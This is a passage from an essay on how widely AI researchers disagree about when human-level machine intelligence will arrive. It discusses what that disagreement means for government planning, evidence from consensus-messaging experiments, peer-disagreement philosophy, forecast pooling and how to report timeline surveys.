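| 2031 | 2036 | 6% | 32% |
| 2036 | 2041 | 41% | 47% |

An official who knew only the date 2042 might think there was no hurry, because a laboratory begun in 2036 would open a year early. Both advisers would give that plan almost a 50% chance of failing. They disagree about whether the government can wait until 2031.

Let F(t) be the chance that HLMI arrives within t years, L the harm that the laboratory would prevent if it were ready in time, and c the extra cost of starting in 2026 instead of 2031. Starting early makes a difference only if HLMI arrives after the early laboratory would open and before the late one would, which means between five and ten years from now. It is worth the money if

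[F(10) − F(5)] × L > c

Anna and Ben give the same median date, but their forecasts support opposite decisions. If the harm amounts to $100 billion and starting early costs an extra $10 billion, the expected benefit of starting early is about $6 billion under Anna's forecast, so the government should wait. Under Ben's forecast it is about $20 billion, so the government should start now.

The calculation leaves out two things that could change the answer. Technology may change so much by 2031 that a laboratory designed in 2026 is obsolete, and a government that waits will learn more, as the researchers' aggregate date has moved by 13 years between one survey and the next. But waiting is risky, because the government might learn that HLMI will arrive in three years. Even on Ben's forecast, starting immediately leaves a 12% chance that the laboratory comes too late, so the government would also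 need protection it could put in place faster.

Anna and Ben differ in how uncertain they are. Advisers can also disagree about the chance of early arrival, which causes more trouble if they don't know how much the field disagrees. In the 2023 survey, some researchers gave HLMI no chance of arriving within ten years, while others gave it 50% or more. A minister who consulted someone from the first group would see no reason to begin, while one who consulted someone from the second might treat the laboratory as an emergency. If each adviser also believed that most researchers shared their view, they would say so, and neither minister would see much point in asking anyone else. A minister who heard both advisers and trusted them equally would plan for at least a 25% chance, which neither had suggested.

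*AI National Security Scenarios*, a report on a policy workshop, concludes that governments must prepare for a full range of possibilities, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. That is sensible advice for anyone who has been planning around a single date, but a government also needs at least rough probabilities to decide how much to spend on each possibility.

The survey of national security practitioners collected some of the right information by asking each person for the years by which AGI-like systems would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having emerged. The 10% date is often the most useful for somebody planning a safeguard that takes years to put in place, but the report's summary gives the median. Even the median leaves little time, since a laboratory begun in 2026 would open in 2031, one year before the typical practitioner's best guess for AGI.

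## What correcting the misperception changes

People who learn that AI researchers' timelines differ by decades might trust the researchers less, plan for more than one date, or carry on as before. Experimenters have tested similar corrections on other topics, but they have mostly told people that experts agree more than the public thinks. An accurate correction about AI timelines would be that experts disagree.

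### Telling people that experts agree

*The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) reports an online experiment with 1,104 Americans. It compared a control group with people who were told, through plain text, a pie chart or a metaphor, that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. The message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 percentage points.

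The investigators call perceived agreement a "gateway belief". In their model, people who think scientists agree become more convinced that climate change is happening, that humans cause it and that it is worrying, and these beliefs make them more supportive of public action. On scales from 0 to 100, the model's estimates imply that a 12.8-point rise in perceived agreement raises the three beliefs by about 1.5, 1.9 and 1.3 points. The effect on support for action is then

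0.08 × 1.5 + 0.08 × 1.9 + 0.19 × 1.3 ≈ 0.5 points

A large change in what people think scientists believe leads to a very small change in what they want done. Even the half point is uncertain, because the experimenters controlled only the message, and the later steps rely on correlations between changes in people's answers.

Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in a much larger experiment, reported in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*. They recruited 10,527 people online, 72% of whom initially underestimated the 97% consensus. The table shows the effect of the message in standard deviations (Cohen's d). The last column converts this into the share of the control group that the average reader of the message would score above, if answers follow a bell curve.

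| Outcome | Effect (d) | Share of the control group exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived scientific consensus | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

A message with no effect would give 50%. Većkalov and colleagues found weak evidence that the message had no direct effect on support for public action. The participants were not representative of their countries, since 68% had a university degree, but the small effects on beliefs and worry were similar in every country.

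The best evidence that such messages can change behaviour comes from the Czech Republic. Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues surveyed 9,650 doctors in February 2021 and found that 89% trusted the approved vaccines (*Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*, 2022). But when 2,101 adults were asked to guess that share, the most common answer was 50%.

In March, Bartoš and colleagues showed a random half of these adults three charts of the doctors' answers. Two weeks later, this group's estimates of doctors' trust were about five points higher than the control group's. From July, when every adult could get a vaccine, until the study ended in November, people who had seen the charts were 3.5 to 4.4 points more likely to have been vaccinated, depending on the statistical controls. Participants reported their own vaccinations, but a separate survey and official certificates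 supported their reports.

Other researchers have failed to find such an effect. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, which covers studies from December 2021, reports that people who perceive more scientific consensus are more supportive of vaccination, but finds no evidence that perceiving consensus causes that support. Timing might explain the difference, since the Czech participants saw the charts before most of them could get a vaccine, whereas by December people had had months to decide.

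### Telling people that experts disagree

None of this shows what an accurate message about AI timelines would do. Some evidence suggests that perceived disagreement weakens support for action. Većkalov and colleagues gave a third group the 97% figure and also told them that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis. Adding the second figure did not increase worry, support for action or belief that climate change is a crisis. Većkalov and colleagues suggest that 88% may have been too low to convince people, citing earlier studies in which even a little perceived dissent undermined the message. But people had already guessed the 88% figure fairly accurately, so they may have learned little from it.

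Other experiments have made scientists seem more divided than they are. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* cites studies in which people perceived less agreement among climate scientists after reading claims by sceptical organisations or news reports that gave sceptics disproportionate space, or after watching a sceptical "climate conspiracy" video. *The gateway (mis)belief model* (Logemann, Rode and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses two American studies in which people saw misinformation about climate science. The misinformation lowered their estimates of scientific agreement, which in turn lowered their support for public action.

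The main worry about publicising disagreement on AI timelines is that people who hear that researchers' dates range over decades may decide that nobody knows anything, or that the government should wait until the experts agree. Companies that want to avoid regulation could encourage the second conclusion, as opponents of climate policy have done by disputing the scientific consensus.

The climate case differs in two important ways, though. Climate scientists do agree, so it is false to say that they don't, while AI researchers do give very different dates. Concealing this would mislead people, and it probably wouldn't work for long, because anyone who follows the news will soon hear researchers contradict each other. Also, the 97% figure is the share of climate scientists who accept a statement. A researcher who gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060 isn't ruling out 2035 in the way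 that a scientist who denies human-caused climate change rejects the consensus.

The public may already know that AI researchers disagree, and may even overestimate how much. People overestimated disagreement among climate scientists and doctors. In the Czech survey, 81% thought that between 20% and 80% of doctors wanted the vaccine, when the actual share was 90%. If people assume by default that experts are divided, an accurate message about AI timelines would correct very little and do little harm.

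Bartoš and colleagues recommend that journalists who report opposing views also say how common each view is. This advice works for a divided field too. An article that quotes a researcher predicting HLMI within ten years could add that half of those who answered the 2023 survey gave this a chance of 10% or more, and that at least 15% gave it a chance of zero. Readers could then see both the disagreement and whether the quoted researcher is typical.

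An experiment could test whether this causes distrust. One group would read only the survey's average date, a second would also see how widely individual forecasts vary, and a third would read nothing about timelines. Everyone would then say how much they trust AI researchers and whether they support particular policies, and would answer again several months later. Each group would need about 6,300 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, about the size of the effect on worry in the 27 countries.

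### Policymakers and colleagues

Bursztyn and Yang (2022), in *Misperceptions About Others*, reviewed 81 papers that measured what people believe about other people, on subjects from immigration to tax evasion. Many also tested corrections, and all but one moved beliefs in the intended direction. In about 40% of studies, the corrections closed at least half the gap between people's beliefs and the truth, and they never pushed beliefs past the truth.

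Behaviour was harder to change. Bursztyn and Yang compare experiments by their persuasion rate, the share of people not already doing something whom the message persuades to do it. If everyone in the treatment group gets the message and nobody in the control group does, the rate is

100 × (T − C) / (1 − C)

where T and C are the shares of the two groups who do it. In the Czech experiment, about 72% of the control group had had a vaccine by the summer and autumn, compared with about 76% of those who saw the charts. The persuasion rate was therefore 100 × 0.04 / 0.28, or about 14%.

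About a third of the studies in the review found rates above 10%, but the great majority of these measured behaviour immediately after the correction. Many of the studies that measured behaviour later found small effects or almost none. The Czech result is unusual because the effect was large and lasted more than eight months. Bursztyn and Yang point out that the delayed studies are also more often about politics, which may partly explain their smaller effects. If so, corrections meant to influence AI policy may have small effects too.

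Bartoš and colleagues suggest that their message lasted because people could easily remember that 90% of doctors trust the vaccines. A wide range of dates for HLMI is harder to remember. A person can also get vaccinated once and on their own, while an official who changes their mind about AI has to persuade colleagues, find money and keep a project going for years.

A correction can also change a belief without affecting the motive behind a decision. Bursztyn and Yang imagine someone who opposes immigration and wrongly thinks that immigrants commit a lot of crime. After learning the true crime rate, that person may argue instead that immigrants take people's jobs. Similarly, a minister who mainly wants to save money might refuse to pay for AI testing on the grounds that most researchers think human-level AI is far away. After learning that many don't, the minister could say instead that the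 experts can't agree.

The correction is more useful to a minister who sincerely wants to prepare. Learning that a substantial minority of researchers expect HLMI by the early 2030s gives the minister a reason to start on slow projects, such as the testing laboratory, and to ask why other researchers disagree. Disagreement justifies delaying only if waiting has little downside and is likely to settle the question.

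Policymakers may need different corrections from researchers. Bursztyn and Yang found that people misjudge groups they don't belong to more than their own, and tend to assume that outsiders hold the opposite of their own views. This comes from a small number of studies, mostly of Democrats and Republicans, so it may not apply to officials and scientists. If it does, an official who expects HLMI late and sees AI researchers as a rival camp would imagine that they all expect it soon. A researcher who expects it late would be more likely to imagine that other researchers agree.

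Correcting the misperception might change what researchers are willing to say. In one study in the review, Saudi husbands were more likely to sign their wives up for a job-seeking service after learning how other men felt about women working outside the home. Corrections had the intended effect, on average, in all of the review's studies of behaviour. If AI researchers with unusually early or late forecasts keep quiet because they think they are alone, a table of their colleagues' forecasts might encourage them to speak. But those who already say what they think might only find out that they are less typical than they supposed.

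### What to conclude from a colleague's forecast

Suppose Nadia gives HLMI a 70% chance of arriving by 2035 and assumes most of her colleagues would say about the same. She then learns that Oskar gives it 10%. As far as she can tell, he is as intelligent, careful and well informed as she is, which makes him what philosophers call an epistemic peer.

According to the equal-weight view, which Adam Elga and David Christensen both defended in 2007, Nadia should give Oskar's opinion as much weight as her own. In Christensen's example, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. If they have been equally reliable in the past, neither has any reason to think the other made the mistake, and both should become much less confident. In Elga's version, Nadia should ask what chance she would have given herself, before working through the question,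 of being right if she and Oskar disagreed. If the answer is 50%, she can't raise it just because she now finds her own arguments convincing.

The simplest way to apply this to probabilities is to average them:

(70% + 10%) / 2 = 40%

The choice of average makes some difference. The arithmetic mean of Nadia's 70% and Oskar's 10% is 40%. Their odds are 7 to 3 and 1 to 9, and the geometric mean of those odds is √(7/3 × 1/9), or about 0.51, which corresponds to a probability of 34%. Treating two people equally doesn't determine which average to use.

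Thomas Kelly objects that the equal-weight view gives too little weight to the evidence. Suppose the evidence that Nadia and Oskar have both studied supports 70%, so Nadia has interpreted it correctly and Oskar has made a mistake. If both move to 40%, her good reasoning counts for no more than his error. Kelly also considers a case in which the evidence supports only 20%, but Nadia and a friend both carelessly arrive at 70%. Averaging leaves them at 70%, and it would be strange if that became a reasonable forecast just because two people had misread the evidence in the same way.

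Defenders of equal weight can reply that Nadia doesn't know she is the one who reasoned well, and Oskar is just as convinced that he did. This reply seems stronger for AI timelines than for a restaurant bill. The friends can check their sums with a calculator, but Nadia and Oskar may have to wait until 2035, and even then the outcome would be only weak evidence about whose forecast was better.

The two views have similar practical consequences here. In later work Kelly treats a peer's opinion as part of the total evidence, so he also thinks Nadia should usually move some way towards Oskar. He differs over how far she should move, and over whether the person who judged the evidence better should move as far as the other. Neither view justifies keeping her 70% simply because it is hers.

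Nadia might still avoid changing her mind by denying that Oskar is a peer. Elga noticed that people who disagree about one complicated question usually disagree about related ones too. Oskar may also think that benchmarks are misleading, that making models larger will soon stop improving them, and that robots are much further away than Nadia believes. If she thinks he is wrong about all of that, she has some reason to doubt his judgment about 2035. But a researcher who takes this too far will count only like-minded colleagues as peers, and will wrongly conclude that informed people agree with her, however many surveys she reads.

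### Shared information and unequal expertise

Averaging Nadia's and Oskar's estimates makes sense if the estimates differ only by random error. That is approximately true if they have studied the same evidence, but not if each of them knows something the other doesn't.

Suppose that both started at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Nadia then ran experiments that moved her to 70%, which means they multiplied her odds by about 9.3. Oskar ran different experiments that moved him to 10%, multiplying his odds by about 0.44. If the two sets of results are independent, someone who knew both should have odds of

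0.25 × 9.3 × 0.44 ≈ 1.0

which is a probability of about 51%, well above the average of 40%. Now suppose that Oskar's experiments had also moved him from 20% to 70%. The combined odds would be 0.25 × 9.3 × 9.3, or about 22 to 1, a probability of 96%. Averaging two forecasts of 70% could never give that answer, because an average always lies within the range of the opinions that go into it. Nadia and Oskar therefore need to exchange their reasons as well as their numbers.

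Shared information also limits how much Nadia can learn from a large group. If n colleagues' forecasts have errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two colleagues' errors is r, their average is only as informative as the average of

n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty colleagues are worth about 1.9 independent forecasters, and 2,778 colleagues are worth 2.0. AI researchers read many of the same papers and use many of the same models, so their errors are probably correlated, though nobody can measure by how much until HLMI arrives. A survey of thousands of researchers should not overwhelm one person's careful analysis just because thousands is a large number.

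If one forecaster is more accurate than another, the weights should be unequal. Suppose that Nadia's errors have typically been half the size of Oskar's, and that the two sets of errors are independent. The variance of her errors is then a quarter of his, so her forecast should get four times the weight:

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 10% = 58%

If Oskar had been more accurate by the same margin, the answer would be 22%. Finding out who is more accurate is difficult because nobody has a track record of predicting HLMI. The closest substitute is a track record on short-term forecasts about AI.

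### The record of short-term forecasts

Experts have tended to expect too little from AI. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast the best score any AI system would achieve on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

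This example is less dramatic than it looks. A reader commented under the post that the test set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. The forecast and the result therefore differ by only a few problems, and a new set could produce quite a different score.

But experts have made the same mistake elsewhere. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The institute reported that the evaluation organisation METR had already measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left.

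*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the forecasts of 169 people who entered a 2022 tournament with the outcomes of 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts in the relevant subjects were about equally accurate overall, and both groups underestimated progress in AI. Professional expertise alone therefore doesn't seem to justify giving someone's forecasts extra weight.

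Experts have kept underestimating AI, and Oskar and the average researcher may be doing the same. That gives Nadia some reason to stay closer to 70%, but doing well on a test falls far short of HLMI. A forecaster can underestimate both how quickly AI will learn to solve programming problems and how much else it would need to learn before it could do every job-related task better and more cheaply than people. These two errors would push the forecast date for HLMI in opposite directions.

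Experts may also have begun to correct themselves. The institute asked panelists in 2025, and again nine months later, how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8. Among people who answered both times, the average expert's rating rose by 0.2 levels and the average superforecaster's by 0.39. Anyone who adjusts expert forecasts for past underestimates has to avoid repeating a correction the experts have already made.

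An early date for HLMI doesn't prove that someone forecasts AI well, either. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on the programming test by 2030, and they could be too optimistic. The institute plans to identify the people who do best on such questions and see what they believe about other topics. Performance on those questions would be a better basis for weighting forecasts than seniority or an early date. If Nadia and Oskar both made predictions about the next year's models, they would soon have a little evidence about whose judgment to trust.

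### Researchers in the middle

A researcher whose date is already close to the median has less reason to change it. Suppose Pia expects HLMI around 2045 and thought nearly everyone else did too. If she learns that her colleagues' dates range from 2030 to 2073, averaging their dates with hers may barely change her estimate, but the discovery should usually make her less certain of it.

How much less depends on how large the disagreement is compared with her own uncertainty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, disagreement between experts and the uncertainty within each expert's own forecast each accounted for about half of the total variation. For a pooled forecast,

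total variance = average variance of individual forecasts + variance between their means

If the two parts are equal, the pooled forecast has twice the variance of a typical individual's, so its standard deviation is about 1.4 (√2) times as large. An expert whose forecast had a standard deviation of 10 years would therefore widen it to about 14 years by adopting the pooled forecast. The half-and-half figure covers all the panel's questions, so the right adjustment for HLMI could be larger or smaller.

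Pia might have taken some of her colleagues' uncertainty into account already, without realising how much they disagreed. She might also have good reasons to think the most extreme forecasts are careless. In either case she should adjust less. But if part of her confidence came from believing that everyone agreed with her, she should give up at least that part.

### How to report a survey of timelines

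Many of these corrections would be unnecessary if reports of surveys showed clearly how much researchers disagree. Two sentences are enough. A journalist could write that when AI Impacts asked researchers in 2023 how many years it would take for HLMI to become 50% likely, the median answer was 20 years and the middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years. The next sentence could define HLMI and give the response rate.

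The Forecasting Research Institute deserves credit for publishing more than a median date for AGI. It reports that, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, experts give a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. These dates show how uncertain the typical expert is, but readers could easily mistake them for the range within which half of the experts' forecasts fall. A good report would give both ranges and say what each one describes. It would also account for the 20% chance of no AGI this century, which lowers the three probabilities to 20%, 40% and 60%.

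The exact question should appear beside the answer, because even careful organisations can paraphrase themselves inaccurately. The main text of the institute's post says AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote defines it as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". The footnote sets a higher standard and omits the cost limit, so a reader who relied on it would misunderstand what the 2050 date refers to.

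AI Impacts could also correct researchers' beliefs about their colleagues by asking respondents to predict each other's answers and publishing the predictions next to the results. The metasurvey of language researchers already did this for whole groups. Grouping the predictions by the respondent's own view would also show false consensus. The numbers in the table are invented.

| "HLMI is at least 50% likely by…" | Actually agree | Average prediction of those who agree | Average prediction of those who disagree |
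|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 25% | 45% | 20% |
| 2045 | 55% | 65% | 40% |
| 2075 | 80% | 80% | 55% |

A researcher who expects HLMI by 2035 could see from the first row that only a quarter of the field agrees, and that people who share this view tend to guess almost half. For someone who doesn't expect it until after 2075, the last row shows that four fifths of the field disagree. These figures are probably more useful than a general warning about bias. When Krueger and Clement warned students about false consensus, the students kept projecting their own views onto others as before, but those who saw the true percentages at least made smaller errors.

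AI Impacts could test whether publishing such a table affects researchers. It would first ask everyone for their own forecast and their guess about the field's, then show the previous round's results to a random half. A few months later it would ask both halves again. If the table works, the half who saw it should guess the field's answers more accurately. The comparison would also show whether they had moved their own dates towards the middle or only become less certain of them.

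Respondents should give their own forecast before they see anyone else's, and later surveys should keep asking for the forecast they would make without deferring to colleagues. Otherwise, correcting the misperception could hide the disagreement. If Nadia and Oskar both adopt the average and report 40% in the next survey, the results will show agreement, although neither has learned anything new about AI. A minister who reads the results won't be able to tell that one of them thinks the evidence points to 70% and the other to 10%.
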